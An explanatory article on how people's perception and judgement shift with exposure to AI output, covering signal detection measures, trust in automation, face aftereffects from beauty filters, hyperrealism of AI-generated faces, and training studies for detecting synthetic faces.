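# How people's perception and judgement adapt to AI systems

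## What adaptation means and how it is measured

Human adaptation to AI systems is the change in how people see, judge and act after repeated contact with the systems' output, such as synthetic photographs, written answers, marks on a medical image or recommended moves in a board game. Some of this change helps people, who may learn to spot a generated face or to recognize which of a chatbot's answers need checking. Some of it may harm them, for instance if a doctor repeats a program's mistakes or searches less carefully when the program is off.

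Most of the methods for studying such change come from older fields. Vision scientists have written about adaptation since at least 1834, when Robert Addams described how still objects seem to move after a person has watched a moving one. Psychologists of judgement have compared human forecasts with statistical formulas since Paul Meehl's 1954 book. Engineering psychologists have studied how far operators trust automatic controllers since the 1970s. These fields use overlapping words for different things, so saying that people "adapted" to an AI system can describe several kinds of change, some desirable and some not.

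### Four changes that look alike

Suppose a moderator named Mara checks several hundred profile portraits a day on a dating site, many of them AI-generated. Beside each portrait, a detection program displays a confidence score, as a percentage, that the portrait is synthetic. After six months, Mara rejects far more portraits than she did in her first week. At least four different changes in her could explain the increase.

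Mara's sense of what a face looks like may have shifted. Suppose the generator gives everybody slightly large eyes. After a morning of such faces, a real person with ordinary eyes looks small-eyed and a little wrong, and she rejects him. Vision scientists call this an aftereffect. Exposure changes what looks normal, so an unaltered image seems distorted in the opposite direction. This is what they mean by perceptual adaptation in the strict sense. Faces produce strong aftereffects, but other images produce them too. Webster and MacLeod (2011), in *Visual adaptation and face perception*, give the example that after someone looks at a tilted line, a vertical line appears to lean the other way. To measure an aftereffect, experimenters can change the test image until it looks normal again. The size of the aftereffect is the amount of physical distortion this takes. A few seconds of exposure can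 be enough to produce an aftereffect, which usually decays once the adapting images are gone, though some changes last longer.

Mara may instead have become better at the task through perceptual learning, a lasting gain in the ability to tell things apart that comes from practice. She would then be rejecting more portraits because she catches fakes she used to miss, while still accepting the real ones.

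A third possibility is that her criterion has shifted, with no change in how she sees the portraits. A criterion is how much evidence a person needs before giving one answer rather than the other. After her manager complained about a fraud case, she began rejecting portraits on less evidence than before. She now catches more fakes but also turns away more real people.

Or she has learned something about the program. In her first week she ignored any figure below 90%. She has since found that portraits marked 70% are nearly always fake, and she now acts on that. This is recalibration, which means learning a new mapping from a signal to what it implies. Here the signal is the program's stated confidence.

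A count of rejections cannot distinguish these changes, but the difference matters to the dating site. If Mara's change is perceptual learning, she will do better even when the program is down. If she has only recalibrated, she will need the program running to do better. If her criterion or her sense of the normal has shifted, she may have exchanged one kind of error for another.

### Sensitivity and criterion

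Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s, separates the ability to tell two classes apart from the tendency to favour one answer. *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience* (2015) illustrates the theory for students with two overlapping bell curves. Each portrait gives Mara a weaker or stronger impression that it is fake. Fakes give a stronger impression on average, but some real portraits look odd and some fakes look fine, so the curves for real and fake portraits overlap. Mara answers "fake" whenever the impression is stronger than her criterion. That answer is a hit if the portrait is fake and a false alarm if it is real. The rates of the other two outcomes, missing a fake and correctly passing a real portrait, are found by subtracting the hit rate and the false alarm rate from one.

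Two formulas turn the hit rate and the false-alarm rate into the quantities of interest:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84, z(0.20) is −0.84 and z(0.95) is 1.64. Sensitivity, written d′ and read "d-prime", measures how well a person separates the classes, whichever answer she tends to give. If the curves are equally wide, d′ equals the distance between their peaks, and a d′ of zero means she is guessing. A criterion of zero sits midway between the peaks. A negative criterion means that she says "fake" readily, and a positive one means that she is reluctant to say it.

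Now give Mara a colleague, Tom, and let both look through the same portraits.

| | Mara | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (fakes called fake) | 80% | 95% |
| False-alarm rate (real portraits called fake) | 20% | 50% |
| d′ | 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68 | 1.64 − 0 = 1.64 |
| Criterion | 0 | −0.82 |

Tom and Mara are about equally good at telling fakes from real portraits, with a d′ of 1.64 for Tom and 1.68 for Mara. With a hundred fakes and a hundred real portraits, each d′ has a standard error of at least 0.2, so the difference is too small to detect. Tom catches 95 fakes in a hundred because he is more suspicious, and he also wrongly flags half of the honest users' portraits. A study that reported only the fakes he caught would make him look like the expert.

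Overall accuracy is also a poor basis for comparing Mara and Tom, because it depends on the proportion of fakes. If half the portraits are fake, Mara is right 80% of the time and Tom 72.5%. Tom's accuracy falls to 54.5% if one in ten is fake and rises to 90.5% if nine in ten are, while Mara's stays at 80%. The same arithmetic applies to one person tested twice. Someone who moves from Mara's figures to Tom's over six months has a higher hit rate but has not become better at telling fakes from real portraits.

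A person who catches every fake has a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite, so researchers correct for this in various ways. *Mistaking imagination for reality* (2021), an experiment on mental imagery, added half a count to the affected cell. When each person judges only a few items, such corrections can change d′ noticeably.

### What a shifted criterion leaves open

The criterion can shift because people see differently, not only because they decide differently, so a change in the criterion with no change in d′ does not prove that perception stayed the same. Witt, Taylor and colleagues show this in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*. They simulated observers who sorted lines into short (5 cm) and long (7 cm) under the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which outward-pointing tails make a line look longer and inward-pointing tails make it look shorter.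 In the simulation, the illusion changed only the perceived length of the lines, and the observers' decision rule stayed fixed at 6 cm. The measured criterion still shifted, while d′ did not change.

An aftereffect can shift both bell curves along the scale while the threshold stays put, whereas a change of strategy moves the threshold and leaves the curves in place. Both have the same effect on hits and false alarms, because the formulas give only the threshold's position relative to the curves. *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* (2018) makes this point about adaptation experiments in particular. If Mara rejects more real portraits because ordinary eyes now look small to her, her figures will match those of someone who has only become more cautious.

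Better experiments can help distinguish a change in perception from a change in judgement. Storrs (2015), in *Are high-level aftereffects perceptual?*, points out that many claims of new aftereffects rely on tasks in which people sort single images into two categories. Mara's job is a task of this kind, which cannot separate the two explanations. Storrs prefers to have people directly compare an image in an adapted part of the visual field with one in an unadapted part. That works for tilt or contrast, but not for an effect that covers the whole visual field, because no unadapted part is left. Another of her tests is named after El Greco. Astigmatism would not explain his elongated figures, as an eye doctor once claimed, because it would have stretched his view of the canvas as much as his view of the sitter, and the errors would have cancelled. By the same logic, a viewer whose perception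 has changed should still match one face to another correctly, because both look different to her in the same way. A bias that remains in the matching task probably comes from judgement.

Some researchers use people's confidence in their answers to test whether perception itself has changed. In *Negative affect interacts with perceptual affective biases*, Murray and Lawson (2026) had 80 people judge blends of happy and sad faces, or of two women's faces, before and after looking at one of the extremes. After each judgement, people said whether they felt sure. The blend at which they were least sure shifted along with the blend at which their answers flipped, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.61. Murray and Lawson take this as a sign that perception had changed, reasoning that a change of strategy alone would not move the point of least confidence.

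A new criterion with a steady d′ shows that people answer differently, but it looks like weak evidence that they see differently. In *Signatures proposed to index perceptual effects emerge in a purely cognitive task*, Chen and Rahnev showed 85 participants a plain number, such as 138, and asked which of two overlapping distributions it came from, one averaging 120 and the other 140. Beforehand, a cue told them which distribution was likelier or paid better. The cue could not make 138 look like another number, yet it shifted the number about which participants were least sure.

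### Trust, reliance and calibration

To describe how Mara deals with the detection program, we need two other terms, trust and reliance. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on autopilots, factory controllers and relations between people, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose something. Reliance is the act of using a program's output, whatever the person says or feels about it.

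Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Mara may say in a survey that she thinks little of the program and still follow it all day, because she has four seconds per portrait. Questionnaire scores can even suggest the opposite of what people do. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while the others caught 18.7%. Studies that only ask people how much they trust an AI system are therefore weak evidence of what those people will do with it.

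The goal is calibrated trust, not more trust. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, for example, failed to step in while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Distrust falls short of the system's capabilities and leads to disuse, as when some paper-mill operators rejected their automated controllers.

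A person's trust can be right on average but wrong in the details, which Lee and See describe using the terms resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. It is poor if Mara trusts a program that is nearly always right about as much as one that is little better than a coin toss. Specificity is whether she trusts the right part of the system at the right time. Her program might do well on portraits from last year's generators and badly on those from a new one, so she would need to trust it on some portraits and overrule it on others. In this stricter sense, calibrated trust changes with the system's reliability from case to case.

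In its narrow sense, overreliance means following an AI's output when it is wrong and one's own judgement would have been right. If Mara would have rejected a genuine portrait anyway, the program's wrong flag did not cause her mistake. To detect overreliance, researchers therefore need to know what the person would have answered alone. One way to find out is to ask for an answer, show the AI's advice, and then let the person change their answer.

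Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) used that design in *Algorithm appreciation*. They had 202 people guess a stranger's weight from a photograph, then told them that either an algorithm or other participants had estimated 163 pounds. They measured the weight on advice, which is how far a person moves their guess divided by the distance between their first guess and the advice. Somebody who starts at 143 pounds and ends at 152 has moved 9 of a possible 20 pounds, a weight on advice of 0.45. The average was 0.45 for advice from the algorithm and 0.30 for advice from people. Logg and colleagues call this preference algorithm appreciation.

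This seems to contradict a better-known result. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) paid people for accurate forecasts, for example of how well business students had done, and let them choose whether their bonus would depend on the forecasts of a statistical model or of a human, usually themselves. People who had seen the model forecast, and therefore err, chose it less often than people who had not, even though 83% of those who saw both forecasters had seen the model do better. They lost much less confidence in the human after seeing the human's larger errors. But algorithm aversion in this sense is a reaction to seeing mistakes. As Logg and colleagues observe, participants who had seen no forecasts from the model tended to choose it over the human. People can therefore move from appreciation to aversion within fifteen forecasts.

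Averages across studies do not show that history. In a meta-analysis of 440 effects from 76,142 people, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found a slight overall aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The aversion varied with the domain and with what the researchers called the system. A general liking or dislike of AI is not calibration, because a person with either can trust good and bad advice equally.

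### Three questions for every case

To describe how someone has adapted to an AI system, we need to know what changed, what feedback drove the change, and whether the change lasts or carries over to new material. Mara's six months show what it takes to answer each question.

To tell what changed, someone has to record Mara's false alarms as well as her hits, and test her both with and without the program. Mara may have improved on her own, or the pair may have improved, though the pair may still do worse than the program alone.

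What Mara can learn depends on the feedback she gets. Participants in the forecasting experiments were told the correct answer after each judgement (ground-truth feedback), but Mara seldom is. Real users she turned away write in to complain, while the fakes she let through mostly stay silent, so she hears about her wrongful rejections but hardly ever about her wrongful approvals. That could make her more lenient without making her better at telling real users from fakes. If her only feedback is the program's verdict, she may learn to agree with the program even when it is wrong.

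To find out whether the change lasts, researchers need to test people again after a break and on different portraits. An aftereffect may fade by the next morning, while a skill may last through the holidays but still fail when the site's fraudsters switch to a generator that draws eyes correctly.

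## Filtered faces and the sense of what looks normal

Mara's morning of large-eyed portraits is invented, but vision scientists have produced the same kind of aftereffect many times in the laboratory. Most of them used photographs that they had stretched, brightened or otherwise altered themselves. In November 2026, a group of psychologists in Hamburg published experiments using faces with smoothed and sharpened skin, similar to the effect of beauty filters on Instagram and TikTok. These experiments test more directly than the earlier ones whether artificial images change what people see as a normal face.

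### The face adaptation experiment

In a face adaptation experiment, people first look at a strongly altered face, called the adaptor. They then see several versions of a face, one unaltered and the others mildly altered, and try to pick out the unaltered one. Their choices usually shift towards the adaptor. Someone who has been looking at a widened face, for example, will pick a slightly widened version because the unaltered face now looks too narrow.

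In *Figural aftereffects in the perception of faces*, Webster and MacLin (1999) expanded or contracted images of faces around a point on the nose. Four people, including the two researchers, practised finding the original face by pressing buttons that changed the distortion. They then looked at a distorted face for five minutes, with eight-second refreshers between test images, and tried to find the original again. They now chose faces closer to the distorted one. The effect carried over to photographs of other people, in some cases at full strength.

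These four people might have misremembered the original, so a second task used 27 people who had never learned which image was the original. They only judged whether each face looked normal or distorted, and the faces they accepted as normal shifted in the same way. Webster and MacLin also noticed that two different adaptors, one on each side of the point where a person was looking, could produce different aftereffects at the same time. A change in how the person chose to answer would be unlikely to cause this. Storrs recommends this kind of comparison, but Webster and MacLin made it only informally because people recognize faces poorly at the edge of vision.

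### Face space and the shifting norm

The usual explanation of the effect relies on face space, an idea that the psychologist Tim Valentine published in 1991. *Face-space* (Valentine, Lewis and Hills, 2014) describes it as a map with many dimensions, in which similar faces lie close together. The theory does not specify the dimensions, which might be the distance between the eyes, the height of the head or something broader such as age. The average of the faces a person has encountered is at the centre, with typical faces near it and distinctive ones further out.

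In the norm-based version of the theory, people perceive a face by its direction and distance from that centre, which is called the norm. Adaptation moves the norm towards the faces a person has just been looking at. Suppose eye size is one dimension, with ordinary eyes at 0 and the eyes in Mara's synthetic portraits at 1. If her norm moves to 0.3, eyes at 0.3 look normal to her and ordinary eyes look small. The synthetic faces also look less odd than before, because they are 0.7 from the norm instead of 1. A shift of this size is realistic for distorted faces, where Webster and MacLeod put the aftereffect at 30% or more of the distortion that caused it.

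A rival account explains adaptation without a norm. On this account, many groups of nerve cells each respond to a narrow range of faces, and looking at one face for a while (the adaptor) makes the groups that respond to it respond less strongly. Neighbouring faces then look less like the adaptor, but the adaptor itself looks the same as before. An average face should work as an adaptor like any other on this account, whereas if there is a norm, looking at an average face should change almost nothing, because it already matches the norm.

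Webster and MacLin's measurements fit better with the idea that the norm itself shifts. After people looked at a distorted face, their match for the undistorted face shifted by 0.24, on a scale where the strongest distortions were −1 and +1. After they looked at the undistorted face, their matches for distorted faces shifted by only 0.04. Some people also came to rate a strongly distorted face they had been looking at as normal.

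Later experiments used the differences between real people instead of artificial stretching. In *Prototype-referenced shape encoding revealed by high-level aftereffects*, Leopold, O'Toole and colleagues built "anti-faces", which lie on the opposite side of the average from a given person. If Jim has small eyes and a long chin, anti-Jim has large eyes and a short chin. After looking at anti-Jim for a few seconds, people often identified the average face as Jim. In their review *Face identity and facial expression representations with adaptation paradigms*, Minemoto and Ueda (2022) report that another person's anti-face affects recognition of Jim less, even when it looks just as unlike him. Contrast between two dissimilar faces therefore cannot explain the whole result. Valentine and colleagues still consider the role of a norm an open question, because models without one can reproduce some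 of the aftereffects.

### Blurred and sharpened celebrities

Buerling, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ran the Hamburg experiments reported in *Face adaptation to artificial filter characteristics*. They used two photographs of each of 30 celebrities and altered the skin in Adobe Photoshop, leaving the hair, eyes and mouth unchanged. One filter blurred the skin, hiding wrinkles and blemishes, and the other sharpened it, bringing out pores and contours.

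Each of the four experiments had 48 new participants, divided into three groups who saw heavily blurred, unaltered or heavily sharpened adaptors. In the first experiment, an adaptor appeared for two to four seconds. After a gap of 300 milliseconds, two versions of a celebrity's face appeared side by side for a second and a half. One was the original, and the other was slightly blurred or sharpened, at a quarter of the adaptor's strength. Participants had to pick the original, going by what they knew of the celebrity from the media.

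In the second experiment, the adaptors were upside down but the test faces were upright. The third had a five-minute gap between the two phases. Participants saw all 360 adaptors, for about 18 minutes in total, then read a geography text before judging the pairs. The fourth repeated the first with a three-second gap.

Buerling and colleagues scored each choice of a blurred face as −1, each original as 0 and each sharpened face as +1, then averaged the scores. Because half of the pairs offered a blurred face and half a sharpened one, the average must be between −0.5 and +0.5. In the table, p is the probability of differences at least this large if the adaptors had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if p is below .05.

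| Gap and adaptors | Blurred group | Unaltered group | Sharpened group | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 milliseconds, upright | 0.268 | 0.391 | 0.428 | .005 |
| 300 milliseconds, upside down | 0.331 | 0.364 | 0.434 | .025 |
| 3 seconds, upright | 0.275 | 0.325 | 0.399 | .052 |
| 5 minutes, upright | 0.202 | 0.291 | 0.332 | .041 |

The group that had seen blurred faces scored lowest every time, as adaptation would predict. But every group scored well above zero, which means they all tended to pick the sharpened face as the original. In the first experiment, participants who had seen blurred faces picked the sharpened face in 71% of the pairs that contained one, compared with 90% for those who had seen sharpened faces. They picked the blurred face in 17% of the pairs that contained one, compared with 4% for the sharpened group. Looking at blurred faces weakened the preference for sharp skin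 but did not reverse it. Buerling and colleagues suggest that visible pores make a face look more real, or that people choose the clearer picture.

This preference makes the effect of sharpening hard to judge. In the first experiment, participants who saw unaltered adaptors already scored 0.391 out of a possible 0.5, so sharpened adaptors had little room to push the score higher. The blurred group differed significantly from the unaltered group in that experiment, but in the other three the only significant difference was between the blurred and sharpened groups. Nobody measured participants' preferences before they saw the adaptors, so the evidence comes from comparing groups of 16 people. In the first experiment, scores varied about four times as much within the blurred group as within the other two, so some people may have shifted a great deal and others hardly at all.

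Buerling and colleagues report an effect at 300 milliseconds, none at three seconds and an effect again at five minutes, but their data hardly support the "non-linear time course" they infer from this. The blurred and sharpened groups differed by 0.124 after three seconds and by 0.130 after five minutes, which is practically the same. The p-value was just above .05 at three seconds and just below it at five minutes. The two experiments also differed in more than the length of the gap, because the five-minute one showed all the adaptors in one block while the three-second one alternated adaptors and tests. A modest effect that lasts at least five minutes would account for all four experiments.

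### General vision or memory for faces

If the filters had changed how people remember a particular celebrity, the effect should have been strongest for the photograph they had just seen. Buerling and colleagues tested this with pairs showing that photograph, another photograph of the same celebrity, or a different celebrity. The effect did not differ significantly among the three kinds of pair in any experiment. But with 16 people in a group, the study could reliably detect only large effects and may have missed a modest advantage for the familiar photograph.

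The effect may transfer to other celebrities because the norm for faces in general has moved towards smooth skin, or because people's sense of how much fine detail looks right in any picture has changed. Upside-down adaptors help to separate these explanations, because turning a face over disrupts the processes by which people recognize it but leaves the blur unchanged. These adaptors still shifted judgements of upright faces. The blurred and sharpened groups were 0.103 apart, compared with 0.160 for upright adaptors, so nearly two thirds of the effect remained.

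With other alterations, the effect depends on the orientation of the faces. In Webster and MacLin's rating task, distorted faces shifted judgements by 0.29 when adaptor and test were both upright, but by only 0.05 when the adaptor was upside down. *Face adaptation* (Kloeckner, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) used the Hamburg method to alter the contrast of celebrity faces. The effect also lasted five minutes, but it did not carry over from upside-down to upright faces.

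For these reasons Buerling and colleagues conclude that the filters act mainly on general vision. Earlier work on blur supports this conclusion. Webster and MacLeod explain that natural images have a balance of coarse and fine detail that looks properly focused, and that viewing blurred or sharpened images, with or without faces, changes which balance looks focused. Still, Buerling and colleagues did not test pictures of houses or cars, which would have been the most direct check.

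The paper is less consistent about memory. The abstract reports no substantial evidence that face memory robustly stores the filter information, while the conclusion favours a change in memory over one confined to perception or the retina, because the effect outlasted a five-minute break. Both could be true if the filter has a lasting effect on people's sense of how much detail a picture should have, but not on their memory of each celebrity. The choice task cannot confirm this. The same adapted viewer sees both faces in a pair and compares them with a remembered standard, so the scores could also reflect a shift in the viewer's criterion.

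### Photographs and cartoons

Pictures can look artificial in ways other than smooth skin. In a conference poster, *Visual Adaptation Shifts Animacy Judgements Across Photographic and Cartoon Faces*, Wu, Huang and Haberman (2026) tested whether the impression that a face is real can adapt. They made a series of blends between a photograph of a face and a cartoon version of it. Twenty-seven people looked at either the photograph or the cartoon for 45 seconds, with a three-second refresher before each trial, and then classified blends that were 20% to 80% real as photographs or cartoons. After seeing the cartoon, they were more likely to call a blend real, and after seeing the photograph, they were more likely to call it a cartoon. The pattern held in a second experiment with 23 people, in which the blends showed seven different identities in random order.

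Wu and colleagues' experiment does not establish their conclusion that the visual system explicitly represents how lifelike a face is. Cartoons differ from photographs in shading, texture and fine detail regardless of who is shown, so adaptation to any of these could produce the shift and carry over to new people's faces. The participants also sorted single images into two categories, the method that Storrs criticizes, so perhaps only where they drew the line between the categories changed, and not how the faces looked to them.

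### From filters to generated images

No published experiment appears to have tested whether looking at AI-generated faces, as such, shifts what people see as a normal face. Some adaptation researchers use generated faces for other purposes. Rutherford's *Auditory Information impacts Face Perception in an opposing aftereffect paradigm*, for example, used AI-generated faces of ambiguous race to study whether spoken cues about race affect adaptation. Its 83 participants adapted to the familiar stretching of the image.

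Generated images could cause an aftereffect only if they differ from real ones in a consistent direction, and there is some evidence that they do. Wang, Webster and Joyce (2025), in *Color statistics of images created by generative AI*, compared real pictures from a web search with the output of three generators, 8,400 images in all. The generated pictures had a narrower range of hue, colour strength and lightness, and the colours of objects matched their backgrounds more closely. Wang and colleagues warn of a "narrowing of our color diet". But they did not test how the pictures affect viewers, and one of their generators, DALL-E 2, dates from 2022. Newer models may not show these differences, or may show others.

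The norm theory suggests that generators whose faces look unusually average would have little effect on what looks normal, because those faces lie close to the norm. Webster and MacLin's undistorted face likewise had little effect. But generators differ in how average their faces look. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* reports that people rated faces from newer diffusion models as slightly less average than real ones.

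Everyday viewing is also more mixed than a laboratory session. Buerling's participants saw adapting faces with the same filter for most of an hour, whereas someone scrolling through a feed sees filtered, generated and untouched faces in turn. Webster and Jiang found no aftereffect when male and female faces alternated at rates between one cycle every four seconds and two cycles a second. Male and female faces shift the norm in opposite directions, so their effects may cancel out. Untouched faces would not cancel the effect of generated ones in this way, but they should weaken it.

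Years of exposure to generated images could still have effects that an hour cannot. Kloeckner and colleagues cite earlier work in which aftereffects from changed distances between facial features lasted at least a week. Nobody has reproduced years of exposure to generated images in a laboratory, and short experiments are a poor guide to its effects. According to Minemoto and Ueda, aftereffects grow with the logarithm of viewing time, so each tenfold increase in viewing time adds about the same amount, but that rule comes from brief exposures and may not hold over years.

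A lasting shift of this kind would make people worse at telling subtle fakes from real photographs. If a generator smooths the skin, people who have adapted to its portraits will find a slightly smoothed face more natural than before and an untouched one rougher. They would accept more of the subtle fakes as real and become more suspicious of real photographs.

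## Learning to tell synthetic faces from real ones

Long exposure to generated faces may make subtle fakes look more natural, but people can also learn what gives a fake away. In several experiments, untrained viewers did worse than chance because they accepted generated faces as real more readily than photographs of real people. Psychologists have since tested viewers on newer image generators and tried to teach them the signs of a fake, with mixed success.

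### Faces that seem more real than photographs

Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) reported the best-known result in *AI Hyperrealism*. They showed 124 White Americans a mixture of photographs of White people and faces made by StyleGAN2, a generator from 2020. StyleGAN2 is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two neural networks train against each other, one producing faces and the other distinguishing them from photographs. Viewers judged 65.9% of the generated faces to be human, compared with 51.1% of the real ones. Miller and colleagues call this effect AI hyperrealism.

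The viewers' average d′ was −0.49. The negative value means that they detected a difference between the two kinds of face but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Miller and colleagues explain this mistake using the idea of face space. A generator tends to reproduce the most common features of its training images, so its faces are close to the average in face space, and average faces look familiar. In a second experiment, with 610 adults, they found that qualities such as proportions, familiarity and memorability distinguished generated faces from real ones, but viewers misinterpreted them. A machine-learning model that used the same qualities could sort the faces accurately.

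People sometimes judge synthetic faces to be real more often than they do real faces, an effect called hyperrealism. Miller and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment by Nightingale and Farid and found this effect for White faces only. This fits their explanation that the effect comes from StyleGAN2's training images, about 69% of which showed White people.

Newer generators do not always produce the effect. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* used faces from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, which forms a picture by gradually removing noise. The 172 participants saw each face for under three seconds. They called 74% of the photographs real but only 43% of the Firefly faces, and their average d′ was 0.85. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) report that 1,664 untrained volunteers did even better, correctly classifying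 85.2% of a set of real photographs and portraits generated by ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. People who reported more exposure to AI did somewhat better, but as Kim and Kim point out, a study done at one point in time cannot show that the public has improved.

Images made through ChatGPT can also pass for real photographs. For *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT a photograph and asked for a fictional person of the same gender and ethnicity, with the same background and lighting. They then matched the colour, contrast and blur of the result to the photograph. Their 110 viewers were right only 43% of the time, with a d′ of −0.50, and recognized about one generated face in five. Kim and Kim's volunteers on mobile phones had caught 80% of the ChatGPT portraits. The two teams may have used different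 image models within ChatGPT, but the editing probably matters too. Unedited ChatGPT portraits are often cleaner and sharper than ordinary snapshots, and the editing removed that clue.

Hyperrealism can change even when the faces stay the same. Gauthier (2026), in *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent*, paired poor webcam photographs with ChatGPT-4o faces in a similar style. The two faces in each pair differed in race and gender in one study but matched in the other, which made the generated face's more polished look stand out. Viewers mistook generated faces for real ones in both studies, but significantly more often when the pairs matched. The effect was not limited to White faces, so the make-up of the training images cannot fully explain it. Hyperrealism seems to depend on the photographs a generated face is compared with, as well as on the generator.

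### Noticing a difference without knowing what it means

Most of Gauthier's viewers were good at telling the two kinds of face apart, but many called the real faces synthetic and the synthetic ones real. Viewers who were better at recognizing objects in general were more likely to get the labels right. In the study with matched pairs, they also improved faster over the trials, although nobody told them which answers were correct.

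Brain responses to real and generated faces may also differ even when people cannot reliably tell the faces apart. In *Neural signatures of hyper-realistic AI-generated faces*, a study from Milan, Proverbio and Dosaikina (2026) recorded electrical activity from people's scalps as they looked at 220 photographs and 220 StyleGAN2 faces. Participants only had to press a button when a face had a bluish tint, not judge whether it was real. In the 26 usable recordings, average responses to real and generated faces began to differ about 170 milliseconds after a face appeared. A separate group of 25 people, who did judge the faces, correctly identified only 33% of the generated ones.

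Proverbio and Dosaikina conclude that the brain remains sensitive to a face's artificial origin even when people cannot detect it, but their results support a weaker claim. The brain recordings and the judgements came from different people, so the study does not show that anyone's brain distinguished faces that the same person misjudged. Another group had also rated the generated faces as more attractive than the real ones (3.12 versus 2.31 on a five-point scale) and more familiar. The brain responses may reflect those differences rather than the faces' artificial origin.

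People who already notice a difference between synthetic and real faces may only need to learn which is which. A short lesson that gives the correct answers could teach them that, even if it did not make the difference any easier for them to see.

### Five minutes of training

*Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested such a lesson on ordinary viewers and on super-recognizers, people who are exceptionally good at recognizing faces. The super-recognizers were volunteers who had scored at least two standard deviations above average on three face tests. Gray and colleagues compared them with paid participants from an online platform and with unpaid volunteers whose test scores were ordinary. Everyone judged 80 photographs and 80 faces generated by StyleGAN3, the successor to StyleGAN2.

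The lesson took about five minutes. People looked at six generated faces, each with a caption describing a visible flaw, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd-looking hairline. They then judged ten faces, learning after each one whether they had been right, and looked at the flawed examples again. None of these faces appeared in the main test. The trained and untrained groups were different people, so nobody could improve by taking the test twice.

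| Group | Training | Fakes detected | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-recognizers | None | 41% | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Super-recognizers | Five minutes | 64% | 0.74 | −0.02 |
| Paid controls | None | 31% | −0.49 | 0.34 |
| Paid controls | Five minutes | 51% | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| Unpaid controls | None | 30% | −0.47 | 0.38 |

Without training, super-recognizers performed at chance and both control groups performed below it. All three groups tended to call faces real. Training removed that tendency and raised sensitivity (d′) in both groups that received it. Trained super-recognizers spotted fakes modestly better than chance, while trained controls only reached chance. The controls lost their mistaken preference for generated faces, but they still could not reliably identify fakes for Mara's dating site.

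Both groups caught about 20 percentage points more fakes after training. The average d′ and criterion values imply that super-recognizers wrongly rejected a little under 40% of the photographs with or without training, while the rate for paid controls rose from roughly 46% to 51%. Much of the controls' improvement therefore came from correcting their bias towards generated faces, and some came from greater suspicion of all faces.

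In a second experiment, new participants saw a real and a generated face side by side and chose which was fake. Being more suspicious of every face cannot help with this task, because exactly one face in each pair is fake. Trained super-recognizers chose correctly 64% of the time, compared with 54% for untrained ones. Among paid controls, training raised the figure from 42% to 48%. These smaller gains confirm that the training did more than make people say "fake" more often.

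### What super-recognizers may be using

Gray and colleagues asked whether super-recognizers owe their advantage to noticing rendering flaws, such as crooked teeth and badly drawn hair. If they already noticed these flaws, training on them should have helped super-recognizers less than controls. But in the first experiment, super-recognizers' d′ was 0.71 higher with training, compared with a gain of 0.42 for the paid controls, and the difference between these gains was not statistically significant. Gray and colleagues infer that super-recognizers rely on something other than rendering flaws.

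Earlier work by James Dunn and colleagues, which Gray and colleagues cite, suggests a possible source of the super-recognizers' advantage. Super-recognizers relied less than other people on how familiar or memorable a face seemed, and these are the impressions that mislead viewers in the averageness account. Still, the argument from equal gains is indirect, because super-recognizers might already know some of the flaws and also learn faster from the lesson. They could then gain as much as the controls despite their head start.

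Super-recognizers might also take more care. Trained super-recognizers spent 4.3 seconds on a face, nearly twice as long as untrained ones, while trained controls spent 3.0 seconds. However, among untrained people, the unpaid controls were as slow as the super-recognizers and no better than the faster paid controls. Slowness alone therefore does not explain the super-recognizers' advantage, though longer inspection may be part of how the training works.

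### Sensitivity or suspicion

Other training studies help show whether people get better at telling the two kinds of image apart or just become more suspicious. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026), 32 US government analysts each judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute lesson and then judged 40 different images. The images included groups and full-length figures as well as portraits. The lesson covered 50 generated images and seven photographs. The photographs had flaws too, such as compression marks, to teach analysts that a flaw does not prove an image is fake.

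Kamali and colleagues report that training raised accuracy by 9 percentage points, from 72%. They attribute the gain mainly to real photographs, on which accuracy rose 14 points, compared with a non-significant 4 points on generated images. This pattern would be unusual, if correct. They cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which training improved detection of generated faces by nearly 20 points but reduced accuracy on real faces by 5.

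Kamali and colleagues' calculations do not support this contrast. Half the analysts judged one set of images before the lesson and another after it, while the other half saw the sets in the opposite order. If one set is harder, the group that sees it last will appear to gain less, and the other group will appear to gain more by the same amount. Averaging the two groups' gains cancels this out. Kamali and colleagues instead subtracted one group's gain from the other's, which cancels any training effect the groups share and doubles the effect of the harder set. Their regression results imply average gains of about 5 or 6 points overall, 8 for generated images and 3 for photographs.

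Their signal detection analysis does average the two groups, and its results are consistent with these smaller figures. The analysts' d′ rose by 0.36, while their criterion moved slightly, but not significantly, towards calling images fake. Training therefore seems to have improved sensitivity, mostly by helping analysts catch fakes, without making them noticeably worse at judging photographs. Some of the gain may come from practice, since no group judged both sets without a lesson in between.

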